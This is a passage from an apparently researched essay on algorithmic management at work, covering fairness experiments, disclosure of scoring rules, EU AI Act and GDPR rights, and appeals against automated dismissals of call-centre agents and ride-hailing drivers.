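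People also expect software to be reliable at mechanical tasks, and may judge it more harshly when it fails at them. Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, asked 258 employees in one experiment and 248 in another to imagine an algorithmic manager breaking a promise. Employees thought the outcome less fair when the promise was for concrete rewards, such as pay, than when it was for long-term support, especially if the manager had no human-like features. Neither experiment included a human manager, so they don't show whether people would forgive a person more easily.

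Reactions also depend on how biased people expect the human alternative to be. *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management* (Moritz and Wehner, 2026) reports three small online experiments in which people generally rated algorithmic management as less just, but the gap was smaller among participants who had experienced discrimination by a human. This may also help explain the warehouse result, since a person who hands out lists can play favourites. Participants also judged discrimination by an algorithm, which they linked to biased data, less harshly than discrimination by a person, which they linked to favouritism. However, *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) found that members of legally protected groups react more negatively when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories the way humans do.

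It also matters whether workers can blame a manager for using the software. *Empirical insights on perceived fairness violation in algorithm-supported managerial decisions* (Klöpper and Messer, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants did a task and a team leader distributed the rewards, with or without help from software. When the reward was unfair, people felt more wronged if they suspected that software had played a part. This seems to contradict the Minecraft experiment, but the AI managers there had no visible boss behind them. A team leader who hands the decision to a system may seem to be avoiding a duty, and Klöpper and Messer did find feelings of betrayal and more retaliation against the manager and the organisation.

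Studies that ask people to imagine decisions made by software probably make it look worse than it feels in practice. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan point out that people tend to underestimate how well they will adapt to a change, and that most have only read about AI managers, often in critical news stories. Studies of workplaces that already use these systems may make them look better than they are, because workers who fear for their jobs may tell researchers they are satisfied.

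Workers' reactions may also depend on how long they have been subject to a system, but the experiments are too short to show how. The main warehouse experiment lasted 15 days and the Minecraft session about 40 minutes. An agent who has been scored by the same system for two years knows how often it gets her accent wrong. She may have a worse opinion of it than a newcomer does, or she may have stopped noticing the errors.

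### Mild reactions and actual fairness

The warehouse and Minecraft experiments show that perceived fairness can improve even when decisions stay the same, and can hold steady even when workers get less. Few complaints after an employer brings in software show that staff accept it, at least for now. They are much weaker evidence that the scores are accurate or the pay is deserved, and weaker still that the employer is entitled to make decisions this way.

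A low number of complaints isn't proof of hidden harm either. The warehouse workers lost nothing by preferring the algorithm, and when two processes produce equally good results, an employer could reasonably choose the one that staff find fairer.

Mild reactions make complaints less useful for finding errors. Someone who doesn't feel wronged by a low score has little reason to challenge it, so software could make as many mistakes as a manager and still face fewer appeals. Discrimination could also go unreported if people do judge it less harshly when it comes from an algorithm. In a call centre, one remedy is to have a person score a random sample of the calls the software scored and compare the results, without waiting for an agent to object.

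## Explanations and disclosure

A call-centre agent can find a mistake in her score only if she knows that software produced it and can learn how. Employers and lawmakers use "transparency" for four kinds of disclosure that might help her. An employer can give notice that a system is in use, publish the system's general rules, give the reasons for a particular decision, or let her see the data the firm holds about her.

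### Four kinds of disclosure after a lost bonus

Suppose a firm scores each call using both the customer's words and the agent's, and pays a monthly bonus to agents whose calls average above zero. One agent's 100 calls average −3, so she gets no bonus.

If a worker loses her bonus and the firm tells her only that software scores her calls, she can stop wondering whether her team leader dislikes her, and she can take the matter to her union. But she still doesn't know why she lost the bonus. Such notice helps most before the system starts, when the firm may still be willing to change it.

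If a call-centre worker loses a bonus because software scored the words in her calls, the general rules would include the word list, the points for each word and the bonus threshold. With these she can change how she speaks on the phone or object to the rules themselves, for example because they penalise her for what customers say. But she can't tell from the rules which of her calls cost her the bonus.

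The reasons for the decision would show, for example, that ten calls during a week of billing errors scored −40 each, while her other 90 calls totaled +100. Without those ten calls, she would have averaged just over one point and earned the bonus. That gives her an argument for an appeal.

A call-center agent who has access to her data can check whether the reasons given for her score are true. For example, the recordings and transcripts might show that the software attributed a customer's "ridiculous" to her. If several agents pool their records, they can also find out whether everyone on the billing line scores badly, which an explanation of one agent's result would not reveal.

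A transcript is hard to interpret without the word list, and the worker can't verify the firm's reasons without the transcript. She may need both to use her other rights. Workers often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium).

### An experiment with 234 platform workers

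Employers also hope that disclosure will make a system seem fairer. Mirbabaie, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency Fallacy*, tested this with 234 people from Prolific, more than half of whom did digital platform work every day. The researchers built a website that appeared to assign each person up to three short surveys. A loading bar suggested an algorithm was searching for suitable ones, but everyone got the same surveys.

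Participants saw one of four versions of the site. One showed only the available surveys. Another also showed how long each survey would take and how many points it was worth. A third left out the times and points but opened with a pop-up explaining how the algorithm matched people with surveys, which participants had to acknowledge by ticking a box. The fourth included both the points and the explanation.

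Afterwards, participants rated the system's overall fairness on a seven-point scale, and distributive fairness (of the rewards) and informational fairness (of the explanations) on five-point scales. The table shows the averages from *Transparency Fallacy*.

| Version of the site | Overall fairness (1–7) | Distributive fairness (1–5) | Informational fairness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 4.76 | 3.48 | 3.17 |
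| Times and points | 4.86 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Text about the algorithm | 4.87 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Both | 4.95 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

Showing times and points increased ratings of distributive fairness by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The text about the algorithm had almost no effect by itself, even on informational fairness. Participants who saw both the text and the times and points rated informational fairness higher than those who saw neither, but the test across all four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.076), so this result is tentative. Differences in overall fairness were small and not significant.

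The text failed even though people noticed it. In a preliminary study, 119 other participants rated the version with the text as more transparent than the version without it (5.0 against 4.2 out of seven). People can therefore recognise that a firm is telling them more without thinking better of its system.

Participants also perceived little unfairness to begin with. Even without disclosure, the average fairness rating was above the middle of the scale, and some participants said they had no reason to suspect the algorithm. Overall fairness correlated much more strongly with trust in the algorithm (0.57) than with any disclosure. The researchers aimed for 280 participants, so they could have missed small effects, and they did not measure procedural fairness.

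Platform workers have more at stake than people filling in a 20-minute survey. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers, who neither understood nor trusted the rules that determine their orders, pay and penalties. An explanation might have helped these workers more than it helps survey participants, though 16 interviews are too few to establish this.

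Disclosure can also be useful without changing anyone's opinion of the system. Of the 56 participants who saw only times and points, 19 turned down at least one survey, compared with six in each of the other groups. Those who refused may have used the figures to avoid surveys that paid badly. But participants who got both kinds of disclosure saw the same figures and rarely refused, so the difference may be due to chance.

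### Disclosure compared with control over the result

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when people can also change the algorithm's decision. They asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks and drinks, which the participants kept. Each person entered a number for how much they wanted each item, and the website Spliddit then calculated a division.

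Spliddit's algorithm chooses the division with the largest product of everyone's satisfaction, which favours balanced results. For example, it would choose a division that gives two people 50 points of satisfaction each over one that gives them 90 and 20. The second has a higher total (110 against 100), but the first has a higher product (2,500 against 1,800).

Participants rated the fairness of the result after seeing the division, again after the researchers showed them how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for and received, and a third time after they had a chance to change the division, first individually and then in a group discussion.

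The general description of the algorithm did not persuade participants that the result was fair. The table of everyone's requests and results reassured some participants, who saw that another person had wanted the items they disliked, but led others to notice for the first time that the shares were unequal. Being able to change the division raised perceived fairness in every group, although only about one group in five changed anything.

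This seems to favour control rather than disclosure, but the design makes the comparison uncertain because every group went through the same stages in the same order. The last stage also included a conversation, and many participants said in interviews that they valued the others' acknowledgement or understood the others' wishes better afterwards. Some of the gain may therefore come from voice and respect. The groups also had no boss, whereas few employers would let agents redistribute staff bonuses.

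Disclosure also changed whom participants blamed. Twelve of them blamed bad results on the people who had entered the numbers, not on the algorithm. An employer could benefit from the same shift, because an agent who is told that her low score came from her own calls may blame herself and never ask who chose the word list.

### Explanations without content

Some explanations reassure people without telling them anything. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 93% if told "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, and 94% if given a real reason. With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference (24% agreed with or without it), but a real one raised agreement to 42%.

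Malin Eiband and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that users of a meal-recommendation program trusted it about as much when its explanations were empty as when they were real. Based on the photocopier evidence, however, a worker who has lost a month's bonus is likely to examine the reason more closely than someone choosing a meal.

The mock platform also gave some participants unfounded reassurance. One participant who had seen both kinds of disclosure wrote that the algorithm had assigned the surveys according to need, although there was no algorithm. Such answers were too uncommon to raise the average ratings, but they show that people can repeat a description of a fair process that they have no way to check.

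Job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment preferred to receive explanations, but they saw only a promise of a "meaningful" explanation, so the experiment measured how much they valued the promise. An employer that uses AI to score calls can test whether its own explanations inform call-center agents by asking them to predict the score of a new call before and after reading the explanation. If their predictions don't improve, they haven't learned from it how the scoring works, even if they are satisfied with it.

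### When an explanation lowers acceptance

An informative explanation can make people less willing to accept a system, because they may learn of a rule they think is wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a participant who had no objection to Spliddit's principle until he saw that it could produce unequal shares, which he thought a fair method should avoid. Call-centre agents might accept "the software measures the quality of your calls" but object on learning that an angry customer's words count against them. Similarly, research on layoffs finds that explaining how the firm chose whom to dismiss makes the decision seem fairer on average, but that people also judge whether the criteria were appropriate.

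An explanation may also reveal that some people did better than others. Fifteen of the participants who had received their favourite items thought the division less fair once they saw that they had gained more than others. In an earlier study that Lee and colleagues summarise, René Kizilcec told students how an algorithm adjusted the grades they gave one another. A general description increased trust, but showing students their original grades and the adjustments reduced trust among those who got a lower grade than they had expected.

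Learning that a decision can't be changed might make people accept it or resent it. Seventeen of Lee and colleagues' participants accepted a division of snacks more readily after trying the alternatives and finding none better. The limit they found was real, because the supply of snacks was fixed. But an agent who hears that "the system doesn't allow changes" learns only that her employer has chosen not to allow them. Learning that ten billing calls cost her the bonus may also make her angrier if she could not have avoided those calls. I know of no experiment that isolates this effect, but it is plausible because people get frustrated when someone visibly ignores their views.

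An explanation can also discourage dissatisfied people from complaining. Seven participants found it hard to say they were unhappy because the displayed numbers made it look as if they had done well. An agent may also feel unable to dispute a precise score.

An explanation that lowers workers' acceptance of a rule may still be worth giving. If the rule is bad, their objections give the firm a chance to correct it. A firm that judges its explanations only by approval ratings will tend to prefer vague ones.

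### What EU law requires

EU law gives workers some right to each kind of disclosure, but at different times and under different conditions. The AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate workers' performance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data whether or not the software uses AI.

| Disclosure | Legal basis | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a high-risk AI system is in use | AI Act, Article 26 | 2 December 2027 |
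| Reasons for a decision based on such a system | AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, though employers may dispute this |
| The logic of a fully automated decision | GDPR, Article 15 | May 2018 |
| A copy of one's own data | GDPR, Article 15 | May 2018 |

Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting a high-risk system into use. Schoebel (2026), in *Die KI-VO im Omnibus*, lists this among the duties of organisations that use such systems. Works councils also have information rights under national law.

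The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields where the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027.

Under the amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when its rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private call centre that installs scoring software in early 2027 might therefore never have to give workers the notice the Act requires, provided the software's design does not change significantly.

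Some transparency duties started on time, on 2 August 2026. They cover products that talk to users or score their emotions, whether or not the product is high-risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). They don't require an employer to tell an agent that software is counting her words. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices.

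Article 86 of the AI Act lets a worker ask her employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, official text). It applies when the employer bases the decision on the system's output, even if a manager makes the final decision. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal would probably qualify, but it is less clear that one lost bonus would.

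The start date of Article 86 is also open to argument. The amending law postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the duties for them, but Article 86 is in another chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules start in December 2027, and that the exemption for older systems also covers Article 86. The wording doesn't settle either point.

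Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 is overshadowed by the GDPR's equivalent and may have limited practical effect.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a call-centre agent can request a copy of her personal data, which her employer must normally provide within a month. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an agent's call score and a team leader's notes on it should be her personal data. The employer may still have to protect the privacy of the customer whose voice is on the call recording.

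When software makes a significant decision without real human involvement, the worker can also ask for meaningful information about its logic. Courts have read this condition fairly broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human checks before it blocked drivers' accounts for alleged fraud were little more than symbolic, so those drivers could demand an explanation. Approval by a team leader who accepts every bonus decision the software proposes might not count as real involvement either.

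The Court of Justice set out what a good explanation contains in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after an automated credit check led a phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The company must explain, in understandable terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested telling the person how much different data would have changed the result. The agent, for example, might be told that she would have earned the bonus without the ten billing calls.

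### Trade secrets and gaming

Employers and vendors object that explanations could reveal trade secrets. In the agent's case the objection is weak, because she needs the word list, the points and the threshold, not the program's code. Christl described how Genesys adds and subtracts points using the vendor's documentation, so that method is hardly secret. The agent still doesn't know the settings her employer chose.

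The trade secret objection is stronger for software that learns its own scoring from data, because the model may be the vendor's main asset. But the model's internal numbers would mean little to the agent, and the vendor can often tell her what would have changed her score without giving her the model. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that where disclosure and trade secrecy still conflict, the company must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. So an employer can't refuse disclosure simply by calling something a trade secret.

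The more serious objection to disclosure is that workers may game the rules. *Transparency Fallacy* notes that platforms often hide their pay rules so that workers can't manipulate them. An agent who knows that "perfect" earns points can say it in every call without helping anyone. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer formalized the argument in 2018. In their model, a worker who doesn't know how much each of two tasks counts divides her effort more evenly between them, and in some circumstances this leaves the employer better off than a published rule would. However, the worker bears more risk, since her pay depends on something she can't know in advance.

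That argument supports hiding the exact weights, but not the system's existence or the reasons for a past decision. Secrecy also doesn't fix a poor measure. If saying "perfect" raises the score without improving the call, the software is rewarding the wrong thing even when agents don't know it. Agents who compare scores may also work out some of the rules, which favors those with well-informed colleagues.

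The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, where knowing the exact triggers helps people avoid them. For ordinary performance scores, an employer can publish the factors and the threshold in advance. At the end of the month, it can give each call-center agent her scored calls and the reasons for the scores. She might still learn over time to do what the software rewards, but she could check the result before losing a bonus.

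## Appeals and human review

An explanation tells a worker why a decision went against her, and an appeal gives her a way to change it. Suppose a call centre uses software to flag agents who deliberately hang up on customers, and treats doing so as grounds for dismissal. One agent's calls kept dropping because of a faulty line. The software recorded eleven hang-ups in two weeks, and the firm dismissed her. To get her job back, she needs to know about the decision, the reasons for it and the deadline for an appeal. She also needs evidence, a reviewer who can overrule the software and a remedy that makes up for the lost weeks. The firm then needs to correct the system so that other agents with faulty lines aren't dismissed for the same reason.

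### Notice, reasons, time and evidence

Dismissed workers usually know about the decision, but many don't know they can contest it. In Washington State, ride-hailing companies must email drivers when they deactivate them (block their accounts) and mention that they may have the right to appeal and to have a representative (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*). Milder penalties often come without notice. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A rider penalized this way sees fewer good shifts but no decision to appeal.

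The reasons have to be specific enough for the worker to answer. The agent can't rebut "You breached our conduct policy", but she can compare a list of eleven calls, with dates and times, with the fault reports for her line. Companies sometimes have good grounds for saying less. In Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, an Uber spokesperson says the company tries to give drivers enough detail to respond without identifying the passenger who complained. Protecting the passenger's identity is a serious concern in a harassment case, but that concern doesn't apply to dropped calls.

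If a worker has only a week to appeal, she may spend it finding out what the firm accuses her of, and if the firm has no deadline to respond, it can leave the case unanswered while she earns nothing. *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* describes an agreement between Uber and the Drivers Union that gives Uber two weeks to answer a driver's request for information and both sides 30 days to settle informally. The agreement doesn't cover drivers who lose access for less than three days.

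The firm usually holds the evidence, and a worker who requests a copy of her records may struggle to use them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that had requested Uber's records on behalf of 258 British drivers. Each driver's records typically came as 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems, and the researchers had to write a program before the non-profit's staff could read them easily. A driver working alone against a deadline would have little chance of making sense of the files.

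### Review in name only

A reviewer rubber-stamps a decision when she confirms the software's output without forming her own view. Even a diligent reviewer may do this if she sees only the software's conclusion, assumes that it draws on more information than she has, or must justify reversals but not confirmations. If one person had to check 189 dismissals in an eight-hour day, she would have about two and a half minutes for each, not enough time to listen to eleven calls.

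Reviewers may often agree with the software because it is usually right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping its decisions. An employer can test reviewers by mixing in old cases where it knows the software was wrong and counting how many they catch.

Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about whether there was real human involvement when Uber blocked drivers for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions. The district court accepted this in March 2021 because two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company blocked anyone. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in April 2023. It considered whether the employees were able to judge the cases, and found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had and that the drivers had never been able to put their case to the employees in person.

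The parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, concerned pay rather than dismissal. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings with no human involved, and the courts ordered the company to explain how it reached those decisions.

Both cases were about information, so winning did not restore the Uber drivers' accounts. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had incurred €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the order to explain. In August 2026, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €826 million for firing drivers through automated systems. A fine that large gives every platform a reason to take human review seriously, but the money goes to the state, not to the drivers.

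### What the reviewer has to decide

Even a careful reviewer can reach the wrong result by asking the wrong question. The software correctly counted eleven ended calls, so the agent loses if the reviewer checks only whether the program worked as designed, but she wins if the reviewer asks whether she hung up on purpose. If the reviewer can also consider whether dismissal is proportionate, an agent who did hang up on one abusive caller might keep her job. According to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, guidance on AI rarely settles which of these things people can contest, or whether they can object to the use of an algorithm at all.

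The burden of proof also matters. Under the Washington agreement, Uber must show just cause for a deactivation in a formal appeal, a standard that unions have long used in grievance arbitration. Seattle has a separate ordinance for delivery and other app-based workers, in force since January 2025, which bars companies from deactivating workers solely because of their combined customer ratings, according to Courthouse News. But until June 2027, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025) may investigate only whether a company followed the required steps, not whether it had a permissible reason for the deactivation.

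Under the Washington agreement, drivers cannot appeal deactivations for sexual harassment, assault, discrimination, fraud, or driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Passenger safety is a strong reason to block a driver quickly, but not to refuse a later hearing. A driver who faces a false allegation of assault probably needs an appeal more than one whose licence has expired.

### Putting the mistake right

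A dismissed agent who wins her appeal after four months has lost four months' pay, so reinstatement alone is not a full remedy. The Washington agreement lets drivers who win their appeals collect lost earnings. According to Fair Work Center's *Deactivation Resources*, workers covered by Seattle's 2025 ordinance are also entitled to back pay if the company can't justify the deactivation. The same guide says they should get 14 days' notice before losing access, which lets some of them appeal while still earning.

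An appeal may restore an agent's job without correcting the system. If the firm deletes the eleven hang-ups recorded against her but still counts dropped calls as deliberate, it could dismiss other agents because of the same error. Lyons, Velloso and Miller, in *Challenging decisions made by algorithm*, argue that a good process for contesting decisions exposes such faults and so reduces the need for future appeals. This works only if someone records why each appeal succeeded and tells the people who can change the software. The reviewer also has to report errors that reflect badly on the firm, which is easier if the reviewer's job doesn't depend on the manager who bought the system.

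### Why success rates don't measure errors

Suppose a firm has 10,000 agents, of whom 100 deliberately hang up on customers (all numbers here are invented). The software catches 90 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. If the firm dismisses everyone flagged, 99 of the 189 people dismissed, or 52%, did nothing wrong. Honest agents so outnumber the others that even a 1% error rate produces more wrongful dismissals than justified ones.

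If 40% of the wrongly dismissed agents appeal, or about 40 people, and 75% of them win, the firm reinstates about 30 and the other 69 stay dismissed. The table compares this with three other cases in which the software makes the same mistakes.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Reinstated | Success rate | Still wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the wrongly dismissed | 40 | 30 | 75% | 69 |
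| All of the wrongly dismissed | 99 | 74 | 75% | 25 |
| 40% of everyone dismissed; the rule-breakers lose | 76 | 30 | 39% | 69 |
| 40% of the wrongly dismissed, but the reviewer confirms everything | 40 | 0 | 0% | 99 |

The first two rows have the same success rate, but nearly three times as many people stay wrongly dismissed in the first row as in the second. In the third, the success rate falls by almost half only because guilty people also appealed. In the last row, the reviewer rubber-stamps every dismissal, so the firm could boast that no appeal had ever succeeded, although most of its dismissals were wrong.

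The success rate of appeals therefore doesn't measure the software's error rate. Neither does the share of all dismissals that were reversed, which is 30 out of 189, or 16%, less than a third of the true figure. As with call scores, the firm needs a random sample. If it thoroughly reinvestigated 50 dismissals chosen at random, it should find about 26 mistakes. It would need a second sample, of agents the software did not flag, to find the ten rule-breakers the software missed.

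In this example, a perfect reviewer would reinstate only ten more of the 40 people who appealed. If all 99 appealed to the original reviewer, 44 more would get their jobs back. An employer that wants to correct mistakes might therefore do better to help people appeal than to refine the review.

### Why people don't appeal

Research on public services suggests why so many people with a good case might not appeal. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes a study of people who had applied for public services in the United States and India. They needed an explanation, but it was not enough, because some feared the consequences of complaining or lacked the legal knowledge to act on it. Human review did not solve the problem either. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed people about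 contesting decisions by public-sector AI. The interviewees wanted help understanding the decision and preparing a challenge, and they wanted to know who was responsible.

An agent who fears losing her next contract has similar reasons to keep quiet. In its *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, the Drivers Union, which represents ride-hailing drivers in Seattle, argued that rights achieve little without people who help drivers use them. The union had an interest in saying so because it ran the centre that provided this help, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion.

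### Drivers' appeals in Seattle, Washington and New York

Seattle was the first American city to let ride-hailing drivers legally challenge a deactivation. From July 2021 to January 2023, drivers could take their case to a resolution centre, with arbitration available. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluated the scheme using about 1,400 case records, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. Yoon-Hendricks (2023) reported in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* that about 80% of the drivers the union assisted got their accounts back.

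More than half of the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned document where the company wanted the original, so it doesn't follow that 80% of deactivations were mistakes. When a driver renews an expired licence and regains access, the original decision wasn't wrong. Companies do, however, seem to have been suspending people for problems that a reminder might have solved.

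Among drivers who regained access, the median suspension lasted 111 days. Of the drivers surveyed, 87% said they relied on ride-hailing income for basic needs. Yoon-Hendricks describes one driver, Anwar Abdella, who said two drunk passengers had attacked him. The police dropped the case and found him not at fault, but Uber, which had deactivated him in September 2022, did not restore his account until August 2023.

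Drivers of colour lost their accounts at about the same rate as white drivers but got them back more often. The researchers concluded that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. Lyft called the method flawed because it covered only reviews requested through the resolution centre. The objection has some merit, because a difference in who sought the union's help could produce the same pattern. This uncertainty is a reason to collect data on every deactivation, which Lyft and Uber are in the best position to supply.

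A statewide system replaced Seattle's in 2023. The Stand (2025), a labour news site, reported that the Drivers Union had helped nearly 2,000 unfairly deactivated drivers return to work in a year. This shows that the procedure helps many drivers, but not how many it fails to help, because the report omits the numbers of appeals and deactivations.

In New York, two organisations have published almost opposite figures on whether drivers who appeal their deactivation are reinstated. The Independent Drivers Guild, which handles appeals under its own procedure, says it won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber told Work-Bites that it could not confirm the 4,000. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund surveyed deactivated drivers, and 95% of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed said they were still blocked, according to Documented's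 *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*.

Both figures could be accurate. The guild counts only the cases it opened, and it may not open weak ones. Reinstated drivers have less reason to answer a survey about being blocked. Neither group is neutral, and the guild dismissed the survey as possibly the product of fraud. Without records of all deactivations, an outsider can't tell which figure is closer to the typical driver's experience.

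A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas avoids part of this problem because it did not draw its sample from appeals. Nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of these said the company later cleared them. But these are workers' own accounts, and some may have blamed an algorithm for a decision a person made.

Better data may come from Seattle's 2025 ordinance. Since July 2025, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards has required companies to report deactivations, reinstatements and statistics on their challenge procedures every quarter. These reports should supply the total missing from every figure above, but they won't show how many of the people who never appealed had a good case.

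### An experiment on the right to contest a decision

Experiments have mostly tested whether an appeal makes a procedure seem fair, not whether it corrects mistakes. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people from Prolific a story in which a bank rejects an online loan application from someone called Kim. They randomly varied four things, which made 24 versions:

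- *Explanation.* Participants either learned how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result, or saw only which information the bank had asked for.
- *Human oversight.* Either software decided alone, or a bank employee checked the cases in which it was unsure.
- *Appeal.* Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again from the original information.
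- *Stakes.* The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Participants then rated the procedure on seven questions about voice, influence and criteria like Leventhal's. The right to appeal strongly affected these ratings, accounting for 14% of the variation that remained after setting aside the other factors. Oversight had no detectable effect, and a Bayesian test found the data about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Explanations improved ratings of the information but not the overall rating of the procedure. The stakes made no difference to either result.

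The table shows average answers to two of the seven questions, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| | No appeal | New information, same decision-maker | Same information, new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| The applicant had influence over the result | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Participants thought the procedure was fairer with an appeal, but every average was still below zero, and on the whole they didn't think Kim had a say. Most of the gain came from the question on whether Kim could get a decision corrected, so the right to appeal seems to reassure people mainly that a remedy exists.

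The two kinds of appeal produced almost the same overall rating, which is convenient for employers but a little worrying for workers, because their practical value can differ a great deal. The agent with the faulty line needs to submit the fault report, and a new reviewer who sees only the eleven hang-ups the software recorded would probably dismiss her again. But if the system misread evidence already on file, a new reviewer is more useful than running the same system again. Participants rated review by a new person as more ethical, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

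The result for oversight seems to conflict with the hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, in which job seekers strongly preferred a human to make the decision. However, the bank employee had a much smaller role, because she reviewed only cases where the software was unsure. Job seekers also compared two systems side by side, whereas each participant in the loan study saw only one. In written comments, more than a quarter of the loan participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not they had read about the employee.

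Participants judged what happened to a stranger, in a study that typically took under eight minutes, and none of them went through an appeal. In an earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, people imagined losing a social media account, and none of the appeal designs tested made the decision seem fairer. A blocked account is more like a worker's deactivation than a refused loan is. I would therefore treat the positive result as evidence that people like having a right of appeal, not about how they feel after using it.

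### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, contains the most detailed rules on appeals against automated decisions at work. It covers about 43 million people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and its rules on automated systems protect the self-employed as well as employees. It doesn't cover agents employed directly by a call centre, who still depend on the GDPR, the AI Act and national employment law.

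The Directive addresses most of the points at which an appeal can fail:

- *Decision.* Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The GDPR, by contrast, has exceptions that sometimes allow software to make such decisions alone.
- *Reasons.* The platform must explain a suspension or closure in writing, on the day it takes effect at the latest. This also applies when software merely supported a human's decision.
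- *Review.* The worker can request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.
- *Remedy.* If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.
- *Correction.* After such a decision, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

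Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to override them, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. That protection addresses one cause of rubber-stamping, the reviewer's fear of punishment for disagreeing with the software.

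The company conducts the review itself, so a driver who wants an independent decision must go to court. The requirement for a human decision also does not specify how much thought the person must give it. A court could follow the Amsterdam ruling and ask what the person knew and could change, but an employee who approves 189 closures in a day might satisfy a literal reading of the requirement.

Before introducing an automated system or substantially changing one, platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives, who have a voice but no power to decide. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and the platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

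Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the Directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the Directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had recently asked the federal government to produce one.

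The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself bind private companies. A driver in Berlin generally can't sue a platform for breaking a rule that Germany has not yet enacted. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting whistleblower protections late. Trade unions have also warned that some countries plan to weaken existing protections in their new laws.

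### Laws and bills in the United States

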